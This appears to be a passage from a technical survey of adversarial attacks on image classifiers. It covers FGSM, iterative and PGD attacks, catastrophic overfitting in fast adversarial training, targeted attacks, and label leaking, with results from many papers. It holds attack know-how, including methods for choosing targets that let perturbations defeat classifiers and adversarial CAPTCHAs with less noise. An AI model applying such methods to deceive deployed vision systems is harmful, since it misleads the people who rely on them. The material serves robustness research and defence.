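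The surplus gives FGSM some protection against anything that later weakens the noise. If a filter removed a fifth of the push on the four-pixel picture, the ratio at ε = 0.25 would fall from 1.17 to 0.93 and the correct label would return. At ε = 0.5 the ratio would fall only to 1.87, and the label would stay wrong.

### What happens on ImageNet as the step grows

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3 with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using step sizes (ε) from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. The classifier's accuracy did not fall steadily to almost zero as ε increased, which it would have done if the push kept growing with ε.

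Even the smallest steps roughly halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy, the share whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring, fell by about 40%. Both stayed nearly level until ε reached 32, then fell slowly towards zero at 128.

The plateau is hard to explain if the push grows in proportion to the step. A step of 32 would then push 16 times as hard as a step of 2, and any image with a ratio above 1/16 at the smaller step should have flipped at the larger one. But *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, reports an FGSM error rate on ImageNet of between 63% and 69% over this whole range, so about a third of the images kept their correct labels.

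Kurakin and colleagues attribute the final decline to the amount of noise. At a step of 128, half the brightness range, people cannot recognise the image either, so the classifier's errors no longer count as adversarial in the usual sense. For their other experiments they kept ε at 16 or below, where people notice little or no noise.

### How a long step overshoots

Curvature can account for the plateau. Suppose a classifier with two labels has a loss of 0.4 on some picture, and an attacker moves every pixel by *t* brightness levels in the direction of the gradient's sign. Along that path, let the loss be

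0.4 + 0.3*t* − 0.025*t*²

The first two terms give the straight line that FGSM relies on, and the third bends it downwards. With two labels, the classifier is wrong when the probability of the correct label is below a half, which means a loss above 0.69.

| Step in levels (*t*) | Loss by the straight line | Actual loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.30 | wrong |
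| 10 | 3.4 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 13 | 4.3 | 0.08 | correct |

The loss peaks at a step of 6 levels. A step of 13 overshoots the peak and weakens the attack, leaving the classifier more confident in the correct label than it was before the attack. Across thousands of images, increasing ε causes some to be misclassified and returns others to their correct labels, so overall accuracy can stay level.

The straight line's error grows faster than the step. In the example, doubling the step from 2 to 4 quadruples the error from 0.1 to 0.4. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that in general the error grows with the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length. They found that the straight line also fits better for shorter perturbations in ReLU networks, which consist of flat pieces joined at angles and have no smooth curvature.

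An attacker who knew the curvature could choose a better step. For an exactly quadratic loss, two slopes along the path are enough:

best step = trial step ÷ (1 − slope after the trial step ÷ slope at the start)

Here the slope is 0.3 at the start and 0.2 after 2 levels, which gives 2 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 6 levels, the true peak. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of this form for steps along the gradient's sign. If the slope does not fall, the rule takes the largest step allowed.

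Even when its size is well chosen, a single step can fall short because the gradient changes direction away from the original picture. A pixel that should brighten at first may need to darken later, but a single step fixes every pixel's direction at the start.

### Many small steps instead of one

The iterative gradient sign method recomputes the gradient as it goes. In the version that Kurakin and colleagues introduced, it works like this:

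1. Start from the original picture.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by one brightness level in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip the result so that no value lies more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 255.
5. Go back to step 2, for a total of ε + 4 or 1.25ε repetitions, whichever is smaller.

With ε = 16, this means 20 repetitions. A pixel value can take two steps in one direction and 18 in the other and still end up 16 levels from where it began, so the attack can correct a couple of wrong steps. On the curved loss above, it would climb to the peak at 6 levels and then turn back instead of continuing past it.

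Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard test of a classifier's robustness, adds random starts to the same loop. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the procedure. The attacker first shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and +ε, then takes repeated gradient-sign steps of a chosen size. After each step the attacker projects the perturbation back into the permitted range, which under the maximum norm simply means clipping every change to ±ε. Because the loss may have several peaks, the attacker repeats the whole procedure from other random starts and keeps the most damaging result. (The name says "descent", although the attack climbs the loss.)

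An attack with more steps takes longer. Wong and colleagues tested their own networks with 50 steps from each of ten random starts, which takes 500 gradient computations per picture, compared with one for FGSM.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of the extra steps on an ordinarily trained Inception v3, which labelled about 78% of unaltered images correctly. Two of their attacks pushed each image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, and a third only pushed it away from the correct label. The table gives the share of images the network still labelled correctly.

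| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps, away from the correct label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

At ε = 16, with the same target and the same limit on each pixel, the one-step attack leaves 29.5% of the images correctly classified and the many-step attack leaves 0.7%. The one-step attack gets slightly weaker between ε = 8 and ε = 16, as expected if it overshoots. But a many-step attack that only pushed away from the correct label still left 25.9% of the images correctly classified, so the 0.7% result depends on the choice of target as well as the small steps.

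One-step examples transferred better between models than many-step examples did, so Kurakin and colleagues recommend one-step attacks when the attacker cannot see the target network. This is probably because many small steps adapt the noise to details of one network's loss, while a single step follows a broad slope that other networks share. They compared the attacks on fairly similar models, so the result may not hold across very different ones. Many one-step images also still fooled Inception v3 after Kurakin and colleagues had printed and photographed them.

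### Training on one-step examples

Training on FGSM images made the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues much more resistant to them, and part of the protection extended to noise made on a different network. The network trained on FGSM images misclassified 19.6% of those made on the original network, while the original misclassified 40.9% of those made on the newly trained network.

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, using 50 machines. They replaced half of each training batch of 32 images with one-step adversarial versions aimed at the least likely label. Accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. The trained network was therefore almost as accurate against this one attack as on unaltered images, where it reached 77.6%.

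The iterative attack with the same target gave the opposite result. At ε = 16, the trained network labelled only 1.5% of the images correctly, hardly more than the ordinary network's 0.7%. Against the iterative attack that only pushed away from the correct label, it labelled 23.2% correctly, slightly less than the ordinary network's 25.9%. Training had made the network resistant to the changes produced by one particular step, but to few others within the permitted range.

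The one-step results also showed signs of this narrowness. When Kurakin and colleagues kept ε fixed during training, their networks became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε at random for every image. Networks trained on FGSM images could label such images more accurately than unaltered ones, because the perturbation revealed the correct label. Training on iterative examples instead took a lot of computation and gave them no benefit.

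### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a small change could make one-step training work, after researchers had for several years considered it too weak to be useful. The change was to start from a random point within the permitted range, as PGD does, and take a single gradient-sign step from there. Wong and colleagues also identified how one-step training usually fails.

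They trained networks on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to 8/255 and tested them with the 500-gradient version of PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test pictures that a network still labels correctly.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
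| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The two zeros come from a collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been gaining robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) loses all of it within an epoch or two, even on its training pictures. Stopping training just before the collapse saves part of the robustness, which is why the results in the second row are so much better than those in the first.

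Testing with FGSM alone does not reveal the collapse, because the network appears to become more robust. In a run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM roughly doubled, from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Training on FGSM images lowers the loss at the point where the step lands. A network can achieve this by keeping the loss low everywhere around the image, which is real robustness, or by bending the loss surface so that the single step passes over a peak and lands where the loss is low. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted a related weakness. Because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will change when the weights change.

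Measurements support the second route. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each picture and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. Until then, PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% above what FGSM achieved, so a single step was almost as good as many. Collapse does not require a deep network, since they also produced it in one with a single convolutional layer, where one filter was enough to make the loss nonlinear.

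Teymourian and colleagues traced the bend by testing a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. They use the term epsilon overfitting for this pattern, in which a network withstands some step lengths but fails at shorter ones. As in the overshooting example, the longer step goes past the peak, but here training created the peak.

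### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves nearly every value by exactly +ε or −ε, so training never includes the changes in between. Their results with a step of 16/255 fit this explanation. That step equals the full width of the permitted range, so after clipping every value ends up at the edge wherever it started, and the collapse returns.

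Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training needs variety in the sizes of the changes. They trained with ten-step PGD but moved every final change to +ε or −ε, so that all the changes had the same size. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the variety is not essential.

They attribute the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations, which stay closer to the region where the straight-line approximation is accurate. Some of the random shift works against the gradient step, and clipping cuts off part of the rest. A step of 10/255 from a random start therefore gives a perturbation with an expected Euclidean length of about 7/255 × √*n*, instead of 8/255 × √*n*. When they ran plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and without a random start, robust accuracy was 45.35%, practically the same as the 45.60% they got with the random start. Plain FGSM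 at 8/255 reached only 36.35%, even with early stopping.

If this account is right, random starts should also fail once ε is large enough, and they did. In the same experiments, FGSM training worked up to 6/255 without random starts and up to 9/255 with them, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Random starts also fail when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 but didn't prevent it.

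*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests another explanation, that a random start helps the network recover from a collapse because it sometimes finds a useful attack direction even after the loss has become curved. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with plain FGSM and no random start still ended up robust, as long as a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how often the collapse happens and the other whether it lasts.

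### Remedies up to 2026

The most direct remedy is to penalise the bend. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a term to the loss that favours gradients that point the same way throughout the permitted range, and this prevented the collapse even at large ε. But computing the extra gradients is slow. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed the method on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,575 seconds of multi-step training it was meant to avoid.

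An approach that needs less computation is to look for pictures whose loss falls when the attack should have raised it, as in the last row of the overshooting table. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse, and penalising them keeps the network from becoming more distorted.

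Teymourian and colleagues instead adjust the step. Their method estimates the best length from the two slopes described above, and gets the second slope with little extra work from the computation that updates the weights. It then draws a separate step for each pixel value, at random between zero and that length. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which many fast methods fail, it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A method based on abnormal examples reached 1.89%, and one that adds extra random noise reached 1.90%. The lead was much smaller on a 100-class selection from ImageNet, where the method reached 18.56% and the other two reached 17.18% and 15.52%.

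Published figures for such methods are hard to compare because authors use different networks and training schedules, so Pan and Yao reran more than twenty of the methods under the same conditions, three times each. The following CIFAR-10 results are for changes of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 |
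| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| LIET, a one-step method from 2025 | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT, a one-step method from 2021 | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out pictures, which amounts to early stopping. The best one-step methods come within about half a percentage point of multi-step training and take roughly 40% as long, but they are less dependable. NuAT fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, while PGD with averaged weights reached 26.90%. Another one-step method averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points across its three runs.

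Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that a network has learned to respond to. On this view, the network responds to the pattern of the training attack instead of the picture. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights. In a plain FGSM run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose. A repeat with more frequent measurements showed that the drop occurred within 75 batches. Moving the weights gradually from a robust state to a collapsed one changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so the loss gave training almost no signal to reverse the change.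 Pictures with the smallest margins tended to fail first.

A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout this drop, so Pan resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out pictures falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The reset works only when training also penalises differences between the scores for original and attacked pictures. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts too, and resetting to it does not help.

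The combined method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as PGD with averaged weights, in about half the time. None of its four runs collapsed, while two of four did without the reset. Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The check on held-out pictures can also miss a failure. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on those pictures while robustness on the test set disappeared.

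## Untargeted and targeted attacks

FGSM pushes a picture away from its correct label without aiming at any particular wrong one. Some attackers need a specific wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fraudster who wants a finance company's model to rate him as a highly creditworthy client. He gains nothing if the model mistakes him for a different kind of bad risk.

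### The two goals and their formulas

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) defines the goals of untargeted and targeted attacks for a classifier *f* that correctly labels a picture *x* as *y*. The attacker looks for an altered picture *x*′ within a permitted distance of *x*.

- An untargeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*.
- A targeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x*′) = *t*, where *t* is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

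Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but not the other way round, so targeted attacks are harder. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) also calls them the more severe threat.

Each goal has its own one-step formula, where *J*(*x*, *y*) is the loss measured against the label *y*:

Untargeted: *x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(gradient of *J*(*x*, *y*))

Targeted: *x*′ = *x* − ε × sign(gradient of *J*(*x*, *t*))

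The first formula raises the loss on the correct label, while the second lowers the loss on the target, which is the same as raising the target's probability. Xu and colleagues describe the targeted version as one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, applied to the picture instead of the weights. It takes no more computation than the untargeted version.

Papers differ in how they use the name "FGSM". Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) apply it to both the untargeted and targeted formulas in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, while *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) lists it as an untargeted attack. On its own, "FGSM" usually means the untargeted formula from 2014.

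With two classes, the untargeted and targeted formulas produce the same picture, because moving away from one label means moving towards the other. The four-pixel classifier from earlier has weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4) and gave the correct label a probability of 0.574. The gradient of the correct label's loss is −0.426 times the weights, and the gradient of the other label's loss is 0.574 times the weights. Adding the sign of the first gradient changes the pixels in the directions (−, +, −, +), and so does subtracting the sign of the second. The gradients also differ in length, but the sign function removes this difference.

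### Where an untargeted step lands

With three or more classes there are several wrong labels, and the untargeted formula does not treat them equally. Suppose a classifier gives a picture the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the first label is correct. As in the earlier cat example, the slopes of the loss with respect to the scores follow from the probabilities, and here they are −0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. If *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the gradients of the three scores with respect to the picture, the gradient of the loss is

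−0.30 × *g*₁ + 0.25 × *g*₂ + 0.05 × *g*₃

The step therefore lowers the first score with a weight of 0.30 and raises the other two with weights of 0.25 and 0.05. The same sum can be written as

0.25 × (*g*₂ − *g*₁) + 0.05 × (*g*₃ − *g*₁)

Each bracket measures how the pixels affect the gap between one rival label and the correct label. The runner-up's bracket has five times the weight of the third label's. The sign function keeps only the sign of the weighted sum, so the third label can reverse the step at a pixel only if its bracket there is more than five times as large as the runner-up's.

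The runner-up's score also starts closer to the top score. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the runner-up trails by 1.03 and the third label by 2.64. The third label can still win if its score changes very steeply with the pixels. For example, a step might close the runner-up's gap by 0.7 and the third label's by 2.8, which would give the third label the highest score.

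On ImageNet, the second-ranked label is often similar to the correct one, and the reported mistakes fit this. Kurakin and colleagues mention one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. Osadchy and colleagues found that FGSM often changed a label to a similar one, such as "hand-held computer" to "cellular telephone".

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) counted such mistakes in 289,244 adversarial images, made from 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. Each adversarial image fooled a network other than the one used to make it. About 71% received a label already among the top five predictions for the original photograph. Of the images made from dogs and other canines, 84.6% received another canine label, although canines make up only 130 of the 1,000 classes. The attacks used many steps, unlike FGSM, so the figures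 show a general tendency for errors to fall in similar classes, not a rate for FGSM.

Handwritten digits behave differently. Wei and colleagues ran untargeted FGSM with a step of 0.2 on the MNIST test digits and recorded how the model classified each one after the attack. The results for five of the ten digits follow.

| Correct digit | Share mislabelled | Most common wrong label | Second most common |
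|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 5 (69.1%) | 8 (8.2%) |
| 1 | 99.5% | 8 (52.4%) | 2 (12.3%) |
| 4 | 95.2% | 8 (57.1%) | 2 (11.0%) |
| 7 | 88.3% | 8 (38.5%) | 2 (31.4%) |
| 9 | 99.1% | 2 (33.6%) | 7 (21.0%) |

For each of the ten digits, the most common wrong label was 2, 5 or 8. Only 7.9% of the 4s were labelled 9, although to most people a 4 looks more like a 9 than an 8. At this step size, the noise seems to push most digits towards the same few labels, whichever label was the runner-up. The expansion above describes the slope at the original picture, and a step of a fifth of the brightness range moves well away from that picture.

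The network also had low confidence in its wrong answers. Wei and colleagues measured the entropy of its output probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and 3.32 bits when ten labels share it equally. After the attack, the average ranged from 2.44 bits for 2s to 3.27 bits for 1s, so for some digits the top label was only slightly more probable than the rest. A small change in the step size can then change the label. One picture of a 1 kept its label at a step of 0.05 but was labeled a 7 at 0.1 and an 8 at 0.2, while another was still labeled a 1 at 0.2.

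### When the choice of wrong label matters

Kurakin and colleagues consider untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have only ten, clearly distinct classes. On ImageNet, they find it uninteresting when a model mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident. If it shouldn't, untargeted success rates on ImageNet overstate the danger of these attacks.

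Near misses are a particular problem for the CAPTCHA Osadchy and colleagues were designing. It shows the user an altered picture and a set of ordinary ones, and asks for the ordinary picture of the same kind of object. A program that mistakes an altered picture of a hand-held computer for a cellular telephone could still choose correctly, because the ordinary picture of a hand-held computer may well be the closest match among the choices.

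This was one of their two reasons for rejecting plain FGSM; the other was that filters were successful at removing its noise. They instead took repeated small steps towards a randomly chosen label until the classifier gave that label with a set confidence. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered image of a Shetland sheepdog as a tandem bicycle with 97.7% confidence.

### Random and least-likely targets

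Kurakin and colleagues tried two targets for a single-step attack: a wrong class picked at random, and the least-likely class, which the ImageNet attacks described earlier also used. The least-likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so a successful attack might make the model mistake a dog for an airplane rather than for another breed of dog.

The choice of target affects how strong an attack appears. Carlini and Wagner report three results for each of their attacks: the average case, with a random target; the best case, with the easiest target; and the worst case, with the hardest. Trying all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet would take too long, so they sample 100 of them.

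In the example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, a step targeted at the third class, the least likely, raises that class's score with a weight of 0.95. It lowers the scores of the first and second classes with weights of 0.70 and 0.25, whereas the untargeted step favoured the second class.

However, the target starts 2.64 behind. Suppose the step narrows this gap by 2 and leaves the gap between the other two labels unchanged. The target's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.28, but the correct label still leads with 0.53. The attack has failed by either definition, although narrowing the runner-up's gap by the same amount would have changed the label.

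With a thousand classes, the gap can be far wider. If the correct label has a probability of 0.9 and the target label has a probability of one in a million, the target's logit is 13.7 lower.

Wei and colleagues point out that too long a step can carry the picture past the region where the classifier gives the target label. A targeted attack then fails, but an untargeted attack still succeeds if the picture lands on a different wrong label.

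### How often one step hits its target

A targeted step that fails to produce the target label may still cause an error, because it lowers the correct label's score as well as raising the target's. Many published success rates include these errors. The one-step attack on Inception v3 that aimed at the least-likely class cut accuracy from 78.4% to 29.5% at ε = 16, but the drop in accuracy does not show how many images received the least-likely label. Osadchy and colleagues report a 97.8% success rate for FGSM on ImageNet. The methods they compare it with have targets, but FGSM does not, so its rate can only measure how often the label changed.

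Liu and colleagues measured the two outcomes separately. Their "matching rate" is the share of images that receive the target label. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks, and picked each target label by hand to be far in meaning from the correct one.

A slow optimisation attack made the network it was designed for assign the target label to every photograph. One-step attacks failed to produce the target label on most photographs, however large the perturbation. A single step was still strong enough to cause errors, since an untargeted step along the rescaled gradient, with a typical change of about 23 brightness levels, made the five networks mislabel between 95% and 99% of the photographs.

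They argue that the misses occur because a one-step attack can only move the picture along one straight line, which passes through the regions of few labels. To illustrate this, they altered a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along a network's untargeted gradient and one at random. Across all mixtures of the two, each of the five networks gave between 9 and 21 different labels out of a possible 1,000. The explanation is plausible but only partly tested, because the experiment used a single photograph and did not test the target's own gradient, which a targeted step follows and which points in a different direction.

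Wei and colleagues got a similar result on MNIST. They tried to get a picture of a 1 classified as each of the other nine digits, using step sizes from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Target | Smallest step that reached it |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 |
| 0, 4, 5, 6 and 9 | none |

One step therefore produced four of the nine target labels. Three of them (8, 2 and 3) are also the labels that 1s most often received from the untargeted attack, so the targeted attack worked mainly for labels the picture was likely to receive anyway. This is again a test on one picture. Across all 1s, the untargeted attack fooled the network 99.5% of the time at a step of 0.2.

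More recent work also finds targeted attacks harder. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that targeted attacks need more distortion than untargeted attacks to reach the same success rate, and that some target classes need much more than others. It excludes pictures that the classifier already assigns to the target class, since these would count as successes without any attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025), which studies systems that let a robot map its surroundings, leaves FGSM out of its targeted tests because a single step is too weak for them.

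Even with strong attacks, attackers who cannot see the network can cause errors much more often than they can choose which error occurs. Liu and colleagues optimised targeted images against several networks at once, then sent them to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They judged that 76% of the images received labels unrelated to the correct one, but only 18% received labels close to the target.

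### Choosing a target that is easier to reach

An attacker who needs a clearly wrong label, but no particular one, can look for a target that is easy to reach. *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Litman and Hajaj, 2026) shows how much this can reduce the step size and the number of iterations. It builds on the CAPTCHA method of Osadchy and colleagues, which repeats targeted sign steps and increases ε when a filter removes the noise. Here ε is the size of each step, not a limit on the total change. To get a picture of a Shetland sheepdog labeled as a sea lion, the method needed an ε of 0.145 and 175 iterations, and the noise was plainly visible. To get the same picture labeled as a hognose snake, it needed an ε of only 0.025 and 76 iterations.

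To a person, a hognose snake looks no more like a sheepdog than a sea lion does, so the attacker has to use the classifier to find such targets. Litman and Hajaj propose two ways of doing this. For the first, they ran the classifier on 50 photographs from each ImageNet class and listed the 20 classes that most often appeared with each class in the top five predictions. The target is the tenth class on the list. The second method uses only the picture being attacked. It ranks the classes by predicted probability and targets the one a set number of places below the top.

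They tested both against random targets on six networks. The table gives the average number of iterations that sign steps needed on three of those networks.

| Choice of target | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up for the picture | 1.42 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 places below the top | 2.11 | 2.55 | 3.21 |
| 100 places below the top | 3.42 | 3.83 | 5.16 |
| 10th most frequent companion | 1.79 | 2.26 | 4.12 |
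| Random | 3.18 | 3.61 | 6.61 |

These averages are far below the counts for the sheepdog, so they are more useful for comparing targets than as absolute figures. The runner-up is the easiest target, as the gaps between scores suggest, but Litman and Hajaj advise against it for a CAPTCHA because the resulting changes can be trivial or unstable. They prefer targets between 5 and 20 places down the ranking. Better targets also reduced the noise, whose average Euclidean length on MobileNetV2 fell from 24.1 with random targets to 18.3 with the tenth companion.

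A target class's rank predicts its difficulty only up to a point. A random class has about a 90% chance of being more than 100 places down the ranking, yet on MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 random targets took fewer iterations than the class 100 places down. The least-likely class is therefore not necessarily the hardest to reach. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and the only non-convolutional network of the six, the number of iterations did not rise steadily even over the first 20 places.

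Choosing targets by their rank for the picture gave a larger advantage as the classifier adapted. Litman and Hajaj retrained MobileNetV2 in five phases, adding 10,000 altered images each time. Between the first and fifth phases, the average number of iterations rose from 42.9 to 62.2 for random targets, but only from 21.3 to 23.8 for targets chosen by rank.

### Label leaking

The untargeted formula uses the correct label to compute the noise, which can spoil both training and testing. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM images. It then labelled 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε. At ε = 8, the attack must have changed the network's answer from wrong to correct on at least 12.1% of the images. They named this effect label leaking. It did not appear when they trained and tested the network with one-step noise aimed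 at the least-likely class, where accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones.

The expansion into scores suggests how the label leaks. FGSM noise always includes the gradient of the correct label's score with a negative weight, so a picture of a cat receives noise that makes it less like a cat to the network. A network that learns to recognise this pattern can answer "cat" even if it would have misread the original picture. Kurakin and colleagues likewise attribute the leak to the simple, predictable way one-step methods alter a picture. The leak disappeared when they used many-step noise, which is more varied, or noise that did not depend on the correct label.

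A label counts as leaked if the network classifies a picture correctly when the noise was computed from the true label, but misclassifies it when the noise was computed without that label. By this measure, the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 also leaked labels, at most 79 out of 10,000, at ε = 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy on attacked digits stayed below accuracy on clean ones and the leaking went unnoticed.

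The remedy is to replace the true label in the formula with the label that the network predicts. This changes the step only for pictures that the network gets wrong, which are now pushed away from the wrong label. The noise can no longer reveal the true label, because the prediction depends only on the picture and the network.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label for testing, but it worked poorly in training. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained with predicted-label noise labelled 40.0% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, hardly better than the 36.7% of an ordinary network. Networks trained with random or least-likely targets reached 72.5% and 72.2%, so they recommend those targets for training. The poor result with predicted labels is puzzling, since the predicted and true labels are the same for most pictures and therefore produce identical noise.

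Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found the effect even in networks that had never trained on noise computed from the true label. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one-step noise aimed at the least-likely class. It correctly labelled 92.3% of unaltered pictures and 95.2% of FGSM pictures at ε = 16.

They argue that label leaking is a natural result of one-step training, which bends the loss. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at each original picture with the gradient at its FGSM version. For steps of one to three brightness levels, the two gradients were slightly negatively correlated on average, so going further in the original direction tends to lower the loss, which is the overshooting described earlier. The gradients at FGSM images were also similar to those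 at least-likely-class images, which would explain why training on one kind of noise affects the response to the other.

Their test images still came from the formula that uses the true label, so the experiment does not rule out that the label contributes. It does show that a network can benefit from such noise without learning to recognise it in training.

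## What the noise looks like and how far it depends on the image

Osadchy and colleagues attributed the success of filters to FGSM noise being small, depending little on the image and resembling salt-and-pepper noise. They added that the noise tends to be "stationary over the image", meaning that it has the same character throughout. They offered these points as observations, without measurements, but other papers contain measurements relevant to each.

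### How small the noise is

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) attacked 100 images from each of three datasets and measured the noise in all three norms. The table gives some of their ImageNet results, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The two Carlini–Wagner attacks minimise different norms, and both aim at a chosen label.

| Attack | Largest change | Euclidean length | Share of pixels changed |
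|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.008 | 3.009 | 99.4% |
| Iterative gradient sign method | 0.004 | 1.406 | 98.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.027 | 0.726 | 98.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean norm | 0.019 | 0.666 | 32.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, count norm | 0.898 | 6.825 | 0.3% |

FGSM noise is small at each pixel, where a change of 0.008 is two brightness levels out of 255. But FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, so its noise has more than four times the Euclidean length of the noise from DeepFool or the Euclidean Carlini–Wagner attack.

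Osadchy and colleagues also tested the 2013 optimisation method, which looks for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean norm. Their filter restored far fewer of its images than of those made with the fast gradient sign method. If a small Euclidean norm made noise easy to filter, the filter should have restored more of them, so this result weakens the first part of the 2017 explanation.

### Comparison with salt-and-pepper noise

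A row of five grey pixel values from an imaginary photograph shows how salt-and-pepper noise differs from FGSM noise. The salt-and-pepper noise changes one pixel, and the FGSM step is two grey levels.

| Version | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 120, 121, 123, 124, 126 |
| With salt-and-pepper noise | 120, 121, 255, 124, 126 |
| With FGSM noise | 122, 119, 121, 126, 128 |

FGSM noise makes a small change to almost every value in an image, unlike salt-and-pepper noise, which makes large changes to a few. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an FGSM step of two brightness levels has a Euclidean length of about 3.04. Salt-and-pepper noise that moved each affected value by half the brightness range would reach that length after changing only 37 of the 150,528 values.

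Of the attacks in the table, the one that minimises the count norm comes closest to salt-and-pepper noise. It changes 0.3% of the pixels, some of them by almost the whole brightness range.

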